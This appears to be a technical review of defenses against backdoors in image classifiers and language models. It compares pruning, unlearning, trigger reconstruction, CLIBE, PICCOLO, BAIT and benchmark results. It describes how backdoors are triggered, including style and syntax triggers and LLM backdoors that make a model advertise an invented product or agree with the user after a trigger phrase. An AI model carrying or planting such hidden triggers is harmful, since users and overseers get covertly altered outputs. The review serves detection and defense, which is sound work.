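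The original tests of NAD didn't include warps or input-specific triggers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested NAD against both on CIFAR-10 and found an attack success rate of about 10.4% afterward, close to chance for ten classes. However, they trained the teacher from scratch on an unpoisoned dataset. A defender with enough clean data to do this might just use the teacher instead of the backdoored model.

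### Pruning neurons that are easy to activate

Like Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons, but it picks those that are sensitive to small changes in the network rather than those that are inactive on clean images.

Suppose a backdoor neuron adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On a clean picture, the weighted inputs total 2.0 and the bias is −2.1, so the output is 0. If the defender increases the weights by 20% and shrinks the bias by 20%, the sum becomes 2.4 − 1.68 = 0.72, and the neuron activates even though the picture has no trigger.

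Wu and Wang searched for the changes of this kind that caused the most errors on clean pictures. They compared a clean CIFAR-10 model with two backdoored ones, one with a BadNets patch and one with Nguyen and Tran's input-specific trigger. Both backdoored models made more errors than the clean model under changes of the same size. Most of these errors were predictions of the target label, which exposed the backdoor without the trigger.

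ANP uses this observation to learn a mask m with one value per neuron. The values minimize

α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

where L is the average loss on clean pictures, w holds the weights and b the biases. The maximum is over changes δ and ξ that lie between −ε and ε for each neuron. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the second favors a network that stays accurate even under the most harmful changes. Each mask value starts at 1 and can fall to 0. At the end, the defender prunes every neuron whose value is below a threshold.

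This needs little data because there are few values to learn. The network in Wu and Wang's tests, ResNet-18, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. The table shows the ASR for four of the six attacks they tested, with 500 clean images. The fine-tuning column uses the higher learning rate.

| Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
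| Blend | 100% | 10.2% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| SIG | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Input-specific | 98.5% | 1.7% | 20.7% | 0.9% |

ANP's advantage over fine-tuning was mainly in clean accuracy, which it reduced by an average of 1.5 percentage points over all six attacks, compared with 7.0 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate reduced the ASR of the input-specific trigger to 1.0%. Evidently, a trigger that defeats Neural Cleanse and STRIP can still stop working when the defender changes the model's weights.

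Wu and Wang explain ANP by assuming that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images, and Fine-Pruning relies on the same assumption. Nguyen and Tran's results suggest that it fails for input-specific triggers. ANP may still work against these triggers because a neuron can be active on some clean images and also be unusually sensitive to perturbation.

### Training against the worst perturbation

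Two further methods also look for the most harmful change, but use it to retrain the model instead of pruning it. I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2022), changes the pictures. It looks for weights θ that minimize

max over δ of the average ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The method adds a single pattern δ to every clean picture, and C limits the pattern's size. One step finds the pattern that causes the most errors, and the next adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite it. The "hypergradient" in the title accounts for how the most harmful pattern changes as the weights change.

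I-BAU searches for something like a trigger, but without a mask or a suspected target label. Its objective suits patches and blends better than warps or input-specific triggers, although CLIP-Inspector's results suggest that a single added pattern can sometimes substitute for a warp.

FT-SAM changes the weights instead, so it doesn't depend on how a trigger changes the pixels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tune the model to minimize

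max over ε of the average ℓ(f(x; θ + ε), y), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is a small change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. Ordinary fine-tuning only requires a low loss at θ, which a backdoored model already has. FT-SAM requires a low loss at all nearby weights too, so it keeps changing the weights even when clean accuracy is high. Zhu and colleagues observed that neurons involved in a backdoor often have large weights, and they designed FT-SAM to shrink those weights. FT-SAM should also work against a warp or an input-specific trigger if its backdoor relies on neurons with large weights.

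### The same defenses on six triggers

The original papers use different models, amounts of clean data and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested eight existing methods and their own under the same conditions. The defender had 5% of the training data, and the main tests used ResNet-18.

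Two of the six triggers were pictures of a sunflower. The BadNets attack used one as a patch, and the Trojan attack used the other, which had a transparent background. The other four were a blend, WaNet's warp, Nguyen and Tran's input-specific trigger, and LIRA. In LIRA (2021), a neural network learns to add a barely visible change to each picture, so the trigger is both functional and dynamic.

The comparison doesn't include NAD or I-BAU. The method most similar to I-BAU is Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU, 2023), which also uses adversarial perturbations to unlearn the backdoor. The first table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, it was at least 98.8%.

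| Trigger | Fine-Pruning | ANP | FT-SAM | SAU | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| Trojan | 2.1% | 100% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 14.0% | 91.1% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Input-specific | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| LIRA | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 93.5% | 89.9% | 92.9% | 90.0% | 92.2% |

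Clean accuracy without a defense averaged 93.7%. ANP removed the warping trigger almost completely but had almost no effect on LIRA, although both are functional triggers. A defense's success against one functional trigger is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

The German traffic signs (GTSRB) gave a different picture. The ASR without a defense was at least 97.1%, and average clean accuracy was 94.2%.

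| Trigger | Fine-Pruning | ANP | FT-SAM | SAU | Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Trojan | 100% | 99.8% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Blend | 97.8% | 96.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 10.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Input-specific | 75.6% | 33.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIRA | 8.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.8% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 93.9% |

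FT-SAM had worked against every trigger on CIFAR-10. Here it removed the warping trigger, the input-specific trigger and LIRA. But the BadNets patch, the oldest type of trigger, still worked every time, and the blended trigger worked on 60.8% of images.

This seems to contradict Nguyen and Tran, who found that they couldn't prune a WaNet model enough to remove the backdoor without ruining the model's accuracy. But the version of Fine-Pruning tested here removed 20% of the neurons and then trained the model on clean pictures for 50 rounds. The training, rather than the pruning, probably removed the backdoor. Liu and colleagues, who designed Fine-Pruning, observed that fine-tuning works better when clean pictures activate the backdoor neurons, which is probably more common with a warp or an input-specific trigger than with a bright patch.

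ANP also did much worse than in Wu and Wang's tests, where it reduced the ASR of a blend attack on the same dataset and type of network to 0.5%. The settings may be the cause, since Iwahana and colleagues used one pruning threshold per dataset. A defender would have no easy way to notice when ANP has failed. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy after ANP was 87.9% for the BadNets patch, which it removed, and 90.8% for LIRA, which it didn't.

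A low ASR can be misleading too, because a defense can lower it by breaking the classifier. With the larger network ResNet-50, ANP reduced the ASR of the warp on CIFAR-10 to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 12.4%.

SAU was the most consistent of the existing methods, though it sometimes reduced accuracy a lot. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 85.8%.

### Reconstructing the effect of the trigger

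Iwahana and colleagues' own method reconstructs what the trigger does to the latent features, without searching for the trigger itself. They start from trigger-activated changes, the differences between a neuron's activations with and without the trigger:

TAC(x) = a(T(x)) − a(x)

Here a(x) denotes the latent features just before the final layer. A defender can't calculate the change in these features without T, but can estimate it from two likely properties. The change should be small, because the trigger is inconspicuous, but large enough to produce the target label.

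For each label t, the method therefore looks for the smallest shift s that moves all the clean pictures into that class. It minimizes

½ ‖s‖², with (w_t − w_j) · (a(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean picture x. The vectors w_t and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The condition means that class t must score at least as high as every other class, leaving aside the layer's bias terms.

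Suppose there are only two classes, "truck" leads "dog" by at most 8 points on any clean picture, and w_dog − w_truck has a length of 2. The smallest shift that turns every truck into a dog then has a length of 8 / 2 = 4. If a backdoor with the target "dog" has reduced the largest lead to 3, a shift of length 1.5 is enough.

A real problem has more conditions, but for each rival class only the picture that is hardest to move matters. With 2,500 clean pictures and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine for each possible target. The problem is also convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution, whereas Neural Cleanse can get stuck at a worse one.

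The target label should need an unusually small shift. The method flags a label if its shift is more than 2 standard deviations shorter than the average for all labels, or 3.5 for TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. It found the correct target in all 18 backdoored models, covering six attacks on three datasets, and flagged none of the three clean models. Iwahana and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each dataset, so three clean models are weak evidence about false alarms. Like Neural Cleanse, the method would also have trouble with backdoors that have many target labels, a case the researchers leave to future work.

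To remove the backdoor, the method fine-tunes the model on clean pictures with the loss

ℓ(g(a(x)), y) + β · ℓ(g(a(x) + s), y)

where g is the final layer and s is the shift for the target label. The first term preserves normal accuracy. The second trains the model to give the correct label even when the features move toward the target class. This is why the method can work on both stickers and warps, since both have to produce the target label in the final layer. It does assume that one shift can represent the trigger's effect on all pictures. That could be wrong for input-specific triggers, but the method reduced their ASR to 0.4% or less on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

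Knowing the target label mattered less than expected. When the researchers used the shift for a randomly chosen label at each training step, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.4% to 4.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.6%. Fine-tuning with the shift was essential, however. When they used the shift only to choose neurons for pruning, the average ASR was still 46.0%. Precisely locating the backdoor neurons, as many removal methods try to do, may therefore be less useful than training the whole model to resist the shift.

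Iwahana and colleagues claim consistently better results than existing defenses, but their tables don't fully support this. SAU had a lower average ASR than their method on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They also write that their method outperformed the other defenses on both ASR and accuracy on ResNet-50, but FT-SAM had a higher average accuracy (90.3% compared with 89.4%).

### Whether the backdoor is really gone

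All these results measure whether the attacker's original trigger still works. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because other patterns can activate the same backdoor after the original trigger has stopped working.

Their argument starts from the direction in which the trigger moves the latent features on average:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

where μ_trig and μ_clean are the average features of pictures with and without the trigger. In one BadNets model, they moved the features of 100 clean pictures along d. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger itself would have moved them. A network compresses many pixel patterns into far fewer features, so patterns that look quite different from the trigger should be able to cause the same shift. Retraining on the original trigger may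 prevent that trigger from moving features along d, but leave the final layer's response to d intact.

The researchers call this a theoretical proof that alternative triggers are inevitable. But it is closer to a plausible explanation, because it depends on several assumptions, including that the trigger moves most images in a similar direction.

To find alternative triggers, they start from a clean picture x and look for a changed version x′ that maximizes

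−ℓ(f(x′), t) + β · (φ(x′) · d), with |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

The first term rewards the target label t, and the second rewards latent features φ(x′) that lie further along d. The experiments used ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with a patch, a blend, WaNet's warp and the input-specific trigger. The three defenses were NAD, retraining on the known trigger with correct labels, and BAN, which fine-tunes a model while perturbing its neurons.

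The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 after two of these defenses.

| Trigger in training | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-specific | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

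The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers once the original trigger's success rate is down to chance, but the rates after BAN and NAD were 63% to 87%. Rates did exceed 90% in another experiment, where the researchers retrained models on alternative triggers with correct labels and then searched again. The new alternative triggers worked on 95% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the ResNet-18 models backdoored with the patch, the blend or the warp.

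It is much less certain that these patterns use the backdoor. The search computes a separate change for each picture, as ordinary adversarial attacks do, and those also succeed against clean networks. Before any defense, a standard adversarial attack aimed at the target label succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the ResNet-18 models with the patch, blend and warp backdoors. Abad, Franch and colleagues recognize this problem and include d in their search to guide it toward the backdoor. But d points from clean features toward features that the model assigns to the target class, so moving along d could produce the target label in a clean model too.

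The natural control would be to run the same search on clean models, using the direction toward the same class. The researchers tested only the original triggers on clean models, where the ASR was close to chance. Without that control, an alternative trigger that works on 80% of pictures could be a remnant of the backdoor or a weakness that the model would have had anyway. The researchers suggest that a single alternative pattern that works on many pictures and models would be stronger evidence.

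These alternative triggers pose a different threat from a planted patch because each requires access to the repaired model and up to 200 optimization steps per picture. With the same kind of access, an attacker could attack many clean models in the same way.

Reese and colleagues are similarly cautious in the TrojAI report, which calls complete removal an unsolved problem. They write that existing methods can reduce the threat, but that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Teams in the TrojAI program developed methods that don't need the trigger. SEAM, for example, first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels, so that the model forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. SEAM then restores the normal task by training the model on a small set of correctly labeled pictures.

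TrojAI scored repairs with a measure that counts both goals:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so the score reflects only the remaining accuracy. ANP's removal of the warp from ResNet-50 would score only 0.13 by this measure, even though the ASR is 0%.

In the program's image repair test of June 2024, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It left an ASR of 24%, and accuracy was only 51% on models that had no backdoor. A method from the SRI team, which corrects the network's activations for each input, scored 0.97 and left an ASR of 7%. It had learned these corrections from 288 example models, half of them with patch triggers, so the high score doesn't show that it would work on warp or color filter triggers.

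## Do triggers in text cause the same problem?

Text triggers cause much the same problem. A defender can often find a one-word trigger by searching for it, but the same search usually misses a trigger that is a writing style or a sentence structure. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects most backdoors with such triggers in text classifiers by changing the model's weights instead of searching for words. Researchers have rarely tested these triggers on large language models, which write text instead of choosing a label.

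In text, the counterpart of a patch is a rare word inserted into an otherwise unchanged sentence. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the trigger "Fermat" changes "I love the movie" to "I love the Fermat movie".

In text, the counterpart of a functional trigger is a rule for rewriting the whole input. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes two such attacks. HiddenKiller gives every text the same structure: a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a verb phrase and a period. For example, "The film is a delight if you like trains" would become "If you like trains, the film is a delight." StyleBkd rewrites the text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Both attacks roughly preserve the meaning, and two triggered texts may have no words in common.

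Zeng and colleagues call inserted words "static" triggers and styles and structures "dynamic" ones, because the wording changes with every input. In the terms used here for images, a fixed sentence structure is more like a warp with a fixed warping field, since the rule is constant and only its effect depends on the input. Their third type of trigger is dynamic in the sense used here, because the attacker leaves the text as it is and adds a continuation, written by a language model, that is different each time. The perplexity of these continuations, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, differs from that of human writing.

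The terms for text triggers also vary. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls triggers "syntactic" when they are inserted tokens (words or pieces of words) and "semantic" when the meaning of the input activates the backdoor.

A simple run-time filter called ONION also uses perplexity. It removes each word in turn and flags the input if the perplexity changes sharply. Removing "Fermat" causes such a change, but removing any single word from a review in biblical style does not, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* describes the style trigger as highly resistant to ONION. Zeng and colleagues report that Beatrix, which compares latent features instead of words, can detect the machine-written continuations.

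### Searching for words

Neural Cleanse can change a pixel's color a little at a time, but it can't change words this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a defender could try to adjust those numbers instead. *LMSanitator* (2023) explains that such a search usually fails to converge or ends at numbers that don't correspond to any token.

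PICCOLO (2022) and a similar method, DBS (2022), search over weighted mixtures of the whole vocabulary instead. In Tao and colleagues' notation, an unknown trigger word is

m × V = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ

where vᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word and mᵢ is its weight, between 0 and 1. This m is similar to the mask in the patch formula, but it selects words instead of pixels. The search adjusts the weights until the mixture produces the target label when added to clean texts. It also tries to move nearly all the weight to one word, because an attacker can't type a mixture.

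PICCOLO reconstructs two such mixtures, takes the ten words with the highest weights from each, and tries these words, alone and in pairs, on clean texts. It also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to these words. Zeng and colleagues tested it on movie-review classifiers, with 40 backdoored models for each type of trigger. PICCOLO found 95% of the backdoors with a single-word trigger and 70% of those with a long phrase, and it flagged 2.5% of the clean models.

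Some words produce a particular label even in a model without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a review seem positive, and recommends excluding such words from the search. Zeng and colleagues found that PICCOLO often reconstructed words that forced a label in clean models trained to recognize toxic comments. Such words are the text equivalent of natural backdoors in image classifiers.

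The search fails when the trigger is a style or sentence structure and no word or short phrase activates the backdoor in most texts. The PICCOLO paper reported some success against HiddenKiller, because many of its rewritten sentences begin with phrases such as "when you" or "if you". Zeng and colleagues dispute this. "When you" was the most common of these phrases in the triggered movie reviews, with a frequency of 32.3%. But when they used it as a trigger in ten backdoored models, the average attack success rate (ASR) was only 41%. "When you" and "if you" together reached 63%, which was still too low for PICCOLO to detect the backdoor.

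A phrase can look more effective than it is if the defender tests it on only a few texts. Zeng and colleagues calculate that a phrase that works on 60% of 400 texts has a 4.7% chance of working on at least 80% of a random sample of 20. This assumes the phrase was chosen in advance. PICCOLO searches for the words that work best on its sample, so its chance of success should be higher than 4.7%, but it should also be more likely to find equally convincing words in a clean model.

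### Changing the weights instead of the text

CLIBE looks for a small change to the model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. The change must make the model give a few ordinary texts a suspected target label, and CLIBE then tests whether it affects other texts in the same way. In a clean model, the change should work mainly on the texts used to find it. In a backdoored model, it may activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so that other texts get the target label too. Wu and Wang used a similar sensitivity to weight changes to choose which neurons to prune in image classifiers.

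The method has four steps:

1. The defender runs a general collection of texts, such as Wikipedia articles, through the model and keeps up to 500 per label that it classifies with high confidence.
2. For a source label s and a target label t, the defender takes up to 80 texts labeled s and changes the weights of one attention layer, which combines information from different words, until the model labels these texts t.
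3. The defender runs the remaining texts labeled s through the changed model and records how far the score for t is above the highest other score.
4. The defender repeats this for every pair of labels and flags the model if these leads are unusually similar for any pair.

In the second step, the weights W become (1 + δ) · W, and the search minimizes

Σ max(max g_y(x) − g_t(x), −κ) − λ · Σ sim(f(x), f(x′))

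with a limit on the size of δ. Here g_t(x) is the score for the target label, and the inner maximum is over all other labels y. The first term stops rewarding a larger lead once t is ahead by κ. In the second term, f(x) stands for the latent features of a text, and sim measures how similar two texts' features are. Zeng and colleagues include it because triggered texts tend to have similar features. They also let the changed layer affect only ten tokens per text, since otherwise the search quickly overfits to the few texts it uses.

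To measure how similar the leads are, CLIBE sorts them into intervals 0.5 wide and calculates the entropy −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of leads in interval i. Leads split evenly between two intervals have an entropy of about 0.7, and leads spread evenly over 20 have an entropy of about 3.0. CLIBE flags a model if the entropy is below 2.0, roughly the value for a standard normal distribution. In one comparison of toxic-comment classifiers, a model with a style trigger scored 1.11 and a clean one scored 2.89.

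The entropy doesn't depend on whether the leads are positive, so a tight group of texts that all kept their original label would also have a low score. Zeng and colleagues still preferred entropy to the average lead, because an attacker could train the model to be less confident about triggered texts.

They tested CLIBE on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers often adapt to classify text. The tasks were classifying movie reviews, restaurant reviews, toxic comments and news topics. They trained 40 backdoored models for each combination of task, model and trigger, 960 in total, and compared them with 960 clean models. They also tested PICCOLO, DBS, and two methods adapted from image classification, FreeEagle and MM-BD, which look for a label with unusual scores. The table shows how many of the 40 backdoored movie-review models each method detected.

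| Trigger and model | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS | FreeEagle | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, BERT | 40 | 19 | 35 | 37 | 0 |
| Style, BERT | 40 | 6 | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| Syntax, BERT | 30 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| Continuation, RoBERTa | 40 | 17 | 40 | 14 | 9 |
| Style, RoBERTa | 40 | 3 | 40 | 13 | 7 |
| Syntax, RoBERTa | 40 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 13 |

CLIBE flagged one of 40 clean BERT models and none of the 40 clean RoBERTa models. Zeng and colleagues gave the other methods one advantage by choosing the threshold that gave each its best score with at most 10% false alarms. CLIBE's threshold was fixed, although they had used 16 clean models to decide how much CLIBE could change a model's weights.

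Across all four tasks, CLIBE detected 97% of the backdoors triggered by continuations, 95% of those triggered by style and 89% of those triggered by sentence structure. The paper reports an average F1 score above 0.90 and an AUC above 0.95, while Zeng and colleagues' 2025 conference slides give figures above 0.95 and 0.98. The averages calculated from the paper's tables are about 0.95 and 0.98.

DBS detected 68% of the backdoors triggered by continuations, but only 25% of those triggered by styles and 20% of those triggered by sentence structures. This fits the comparison with images, since a continuation leaves the original text intact, much like a patch whose pattern varies. But DBS also found every style backdoor in the RoBERTa movie-review models, so the parallel isn't exact. A style may sometimes leave enough traces in individual words for a word search to find the backdoor, just as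 early WaNet models responded to a few scattered pixels.

CLIBE wasn't always the best method either. FreeEagle found 37 of the 40 syntax backdoors in RoBERTa models for toxic comments with no false alarms, while CLIBE found 33 and flagged four of 40 clean models. CLIBE did worse when the trigger worked only on news articles about one topic, finding 58% of the syntax backdoors. PICCOLO found 54% but had a slightly higher AUC.

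Zeng and colleagues also tried to evade CLIBE, their own method. When they trained models so that their confidence on triggered texts varied widely, CLIBE still found over 90% of the backdoors triggered by continuations or styles and over 70% of those triggered by sentence structures. It also found all 20 backdoors confined to the layers before the one it changes.

Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. CLIBE flagged three, two of which scored only just below the threshold. Those two made few mistakes on texts with the three types of trigger. The third, a toxic-comment classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. They suspect a planted backdoor, but a normally trained model might also have this weakness.

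### Large language models

The TrojAI competition's text rounds don't test whether detectors can find triggers based on style or sentence structure, because none of the models had one. Reese and colleagues report that the organizers inserted single words or short phrases and didn't explore a text equivalent of the sepia filter. The first triggers for large language models were easy to detect because each had a fixed response. The models had also memorized the triggers, so a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when a prompt contained only "mercury". In later models, the trigger was still a fixed phrase but the response varied. For example, a model might answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product.

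Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The text rounds can't support a claim this broad, because they only tested inserted words and phrases, but it is a reasonable warning about searching for trigger words. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tests detection and trigger reconstruction on language models, PICCOLO scored at most 6 out of 30 at recovering triggers in the additional experiments, even though the triggers were fixed tokens and short phrases.

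BAIT (2025) reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that it relies on a backdoored model completing the planted response once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to several ordinary prompts. It then looks for a next token z with a high average probability

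Q(z) = average over prompts x of P(z | x, response so far)

and continues from there. Suppose the planted response is "Visit the lighthouse museum today". If the defender starts the answers to questions about soup, taxes and chess with "Visit", a clean model will probably continue each one differently. A backdoored model may continue all three with "the lighthouse museum today", which would reveal the backdoor.

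*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. This average doesn't show how well BAIT handled each type.

In principle, BAIT could also find a fixed response activated by a style, because it doesn't need the trigger. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length, which, like style, is a property of the whole text. BAIT also depends on the response being the same for every prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with whatever answer the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". This trigger is as simple as a patch, but BAIT has no fixed response to reconstruct.

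Patcher, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), starts from a single reported case in which the model gave an unsafe answer. For each token in the prompt, it calculates how strongly a small change to the embedding eᵢ would affect the probability of that answer r:

Sᵢ = ‖∇ log P(r | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ

It then splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, treats the high-scoring group as the trigger, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests with or without those tokens. In one example, the trigger is "Current year: 2026". A writing style used as a trigger would be harder to isolate this way because it affects the wording of the whole prompt.

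Two other projects tested triggers that change the whole text. *ConfGuard* (2025) is a detection method, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to remove unknown backdoors. The table compares the triggers used to test *CSO-LLM* and these two methods.

| Method | Inserted words or phrases | Sentence structures | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSO-LLM* | yes | no | no |
| *ConfGuard* | yes | one | no |
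| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | yes | two | Bible and Shakespeare |

*ConfGuard* used three fixed target sentences, so its tests don't cover responses that vary with the prompt. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* ran each experiment only once, so small differences between triggers are hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues also extended CLIBE to text-generating models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and detected 80% to 100% of the backdoors, but the triggers in that experiment were again inserted words and phrases.

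## How far can the published results be trusted?

The published results are fairly reliable for the triggers, datasets and poisoning rates used in the experiments, but they often don't hold under other conditions. Researchers have tested most defenses against only a few types of trigger, and few defenses against an attacker who knows how they work. Theoretical work also shows that no defense can recognize every trigger without assumptions about the attack or the data, and that a dishonest trainer can build some backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

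### Which triggers researchers test

In their survey of research up to 2022, Cinà and colleagues matched more than 70 defenses with the attacks used to test them. Researchers had tested around fifty defenses on patches but only eleven on semantic triggers, such as a smile or a pair of sunglasses. They had tested about 20 on functional triggers, which in the survey include warps and filters. They had tested only about five on functional triggers that a neural network learns to generate, such as Nguyen and Tran's input-specific trigger.

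Cinà and colleagues estimate that researchers had tested only about one defense in six on more than one kind of trigger. The 16 defenses they name would put the share closer to one in five, but even then most had been tested on only one kind.

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues suggests that little has changed. Of the 181 papers they list by year, 135 date from 2023 or later, so most of these defenses are newer than the earlier survey. Even so, most evaluations use simple, visible patches, and few include imperceptible triggers or clean-label attacks. Researchers evaluated over 73% of the defenses on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

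Researchers also tend to compare new defenses with old ones. STRIP and Fine-Pruning are the second and third most common baselines, according to Abad and colleagues. Both failed against Nguyen and Tran's warping attack in 2021, so a new defense that beats them on warping triggers may still be worse than other recent defenses.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 16 defenses against five attacks, including a patch, a blend and the WaNet warp. They found that good results on simple datasets did not carry over to realistic ones, and that some defenses did substantially worse than their designers had claimed.

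Some recent papers test a wider range of triggers. Iwahana and colleagues used six, including a warp and an input-specific trigger. Abbasi and colleagues' survey groups defenses by the attacks each could plausibly counter. This helps reveal gaps, but only experiments can show whether a defense works against those attacks.

### Comparing defenses under the same conditions

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends such side-by-side tests to 12 attacks and 16 defenses under common conditions. It covers four datasets and four types of network, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pictures poisoned. Each defense based on fine-tuning received the same amount of clean data, 5% of the training set.

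BackdoorBench reports 11,492 evaluations. Testing every combination would have required 15,360, so about a quarter are missing. This may be partly because some defenses, including ANP, rely on batch normalization layers, which not every network has.

To compare defenses, Wu and colleagues combine the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy into one score, the defense effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in ASR − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

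The falls in attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy are fractions between 0 and 1, and a rise in either counts as 0. A defense that changes neither scores 0.5. A defense that lowers ASR from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 94% to 91% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96.

The choice of score can affect how defenses rank. ANP's removal of the warp from ResNet-50 scored only 0.13 under TrojAI's fidelity measure. Under the score used here, it would get about 0.6 if the ASR was 100% beforehand. A defense that left accuracy unchanged but lowered the ASR only from 100% to 80% would also get 0.6, although its model would still have a working backdoor and the model ANP produced is useless as a classifier.

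Most defenses removed the BadNets patch easily. The blended trigger was much harder to remove, and every defense rated low against it on all four datasets. It is a fixed pattern from 2017, so newer or more variable triggers are not necessarily harder to remove. Iwahana and colleagues' results on German traffic signs also fit this, since several defenses removed the warping trigger but not the blended one.

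How well a defense works can depend on the dataset. ANP did well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures did badly on all four datasets, and Wu and colleagues advise against using them.

A low ASR also means different things on different datasets. When models no longer gave the target label for a triggered picture, they usually gave the correct label on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but often gave another wrong label on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. But their ordinary ResNet model classified only 57.8% of clean Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, so even a perfect repair would have left many errors.

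A higher poisoning rate made backdoors harder to remove for only some defenses. The table shows the general pattern on CIFAR-10.

| Defenses | ASR after the defense |
|---|---|
| Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, DBD | usually rises |
| Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse with retraining | often rises, then falls |
| ANP, I-BAU | low throughout, except for a few attacks |

Wu and colleagues attribute the second pattern to how well the backdoored model fits clean data before fine-tuning. With 5% poison, the model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed its weights little. With 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights more, which disrupted the backdoor.

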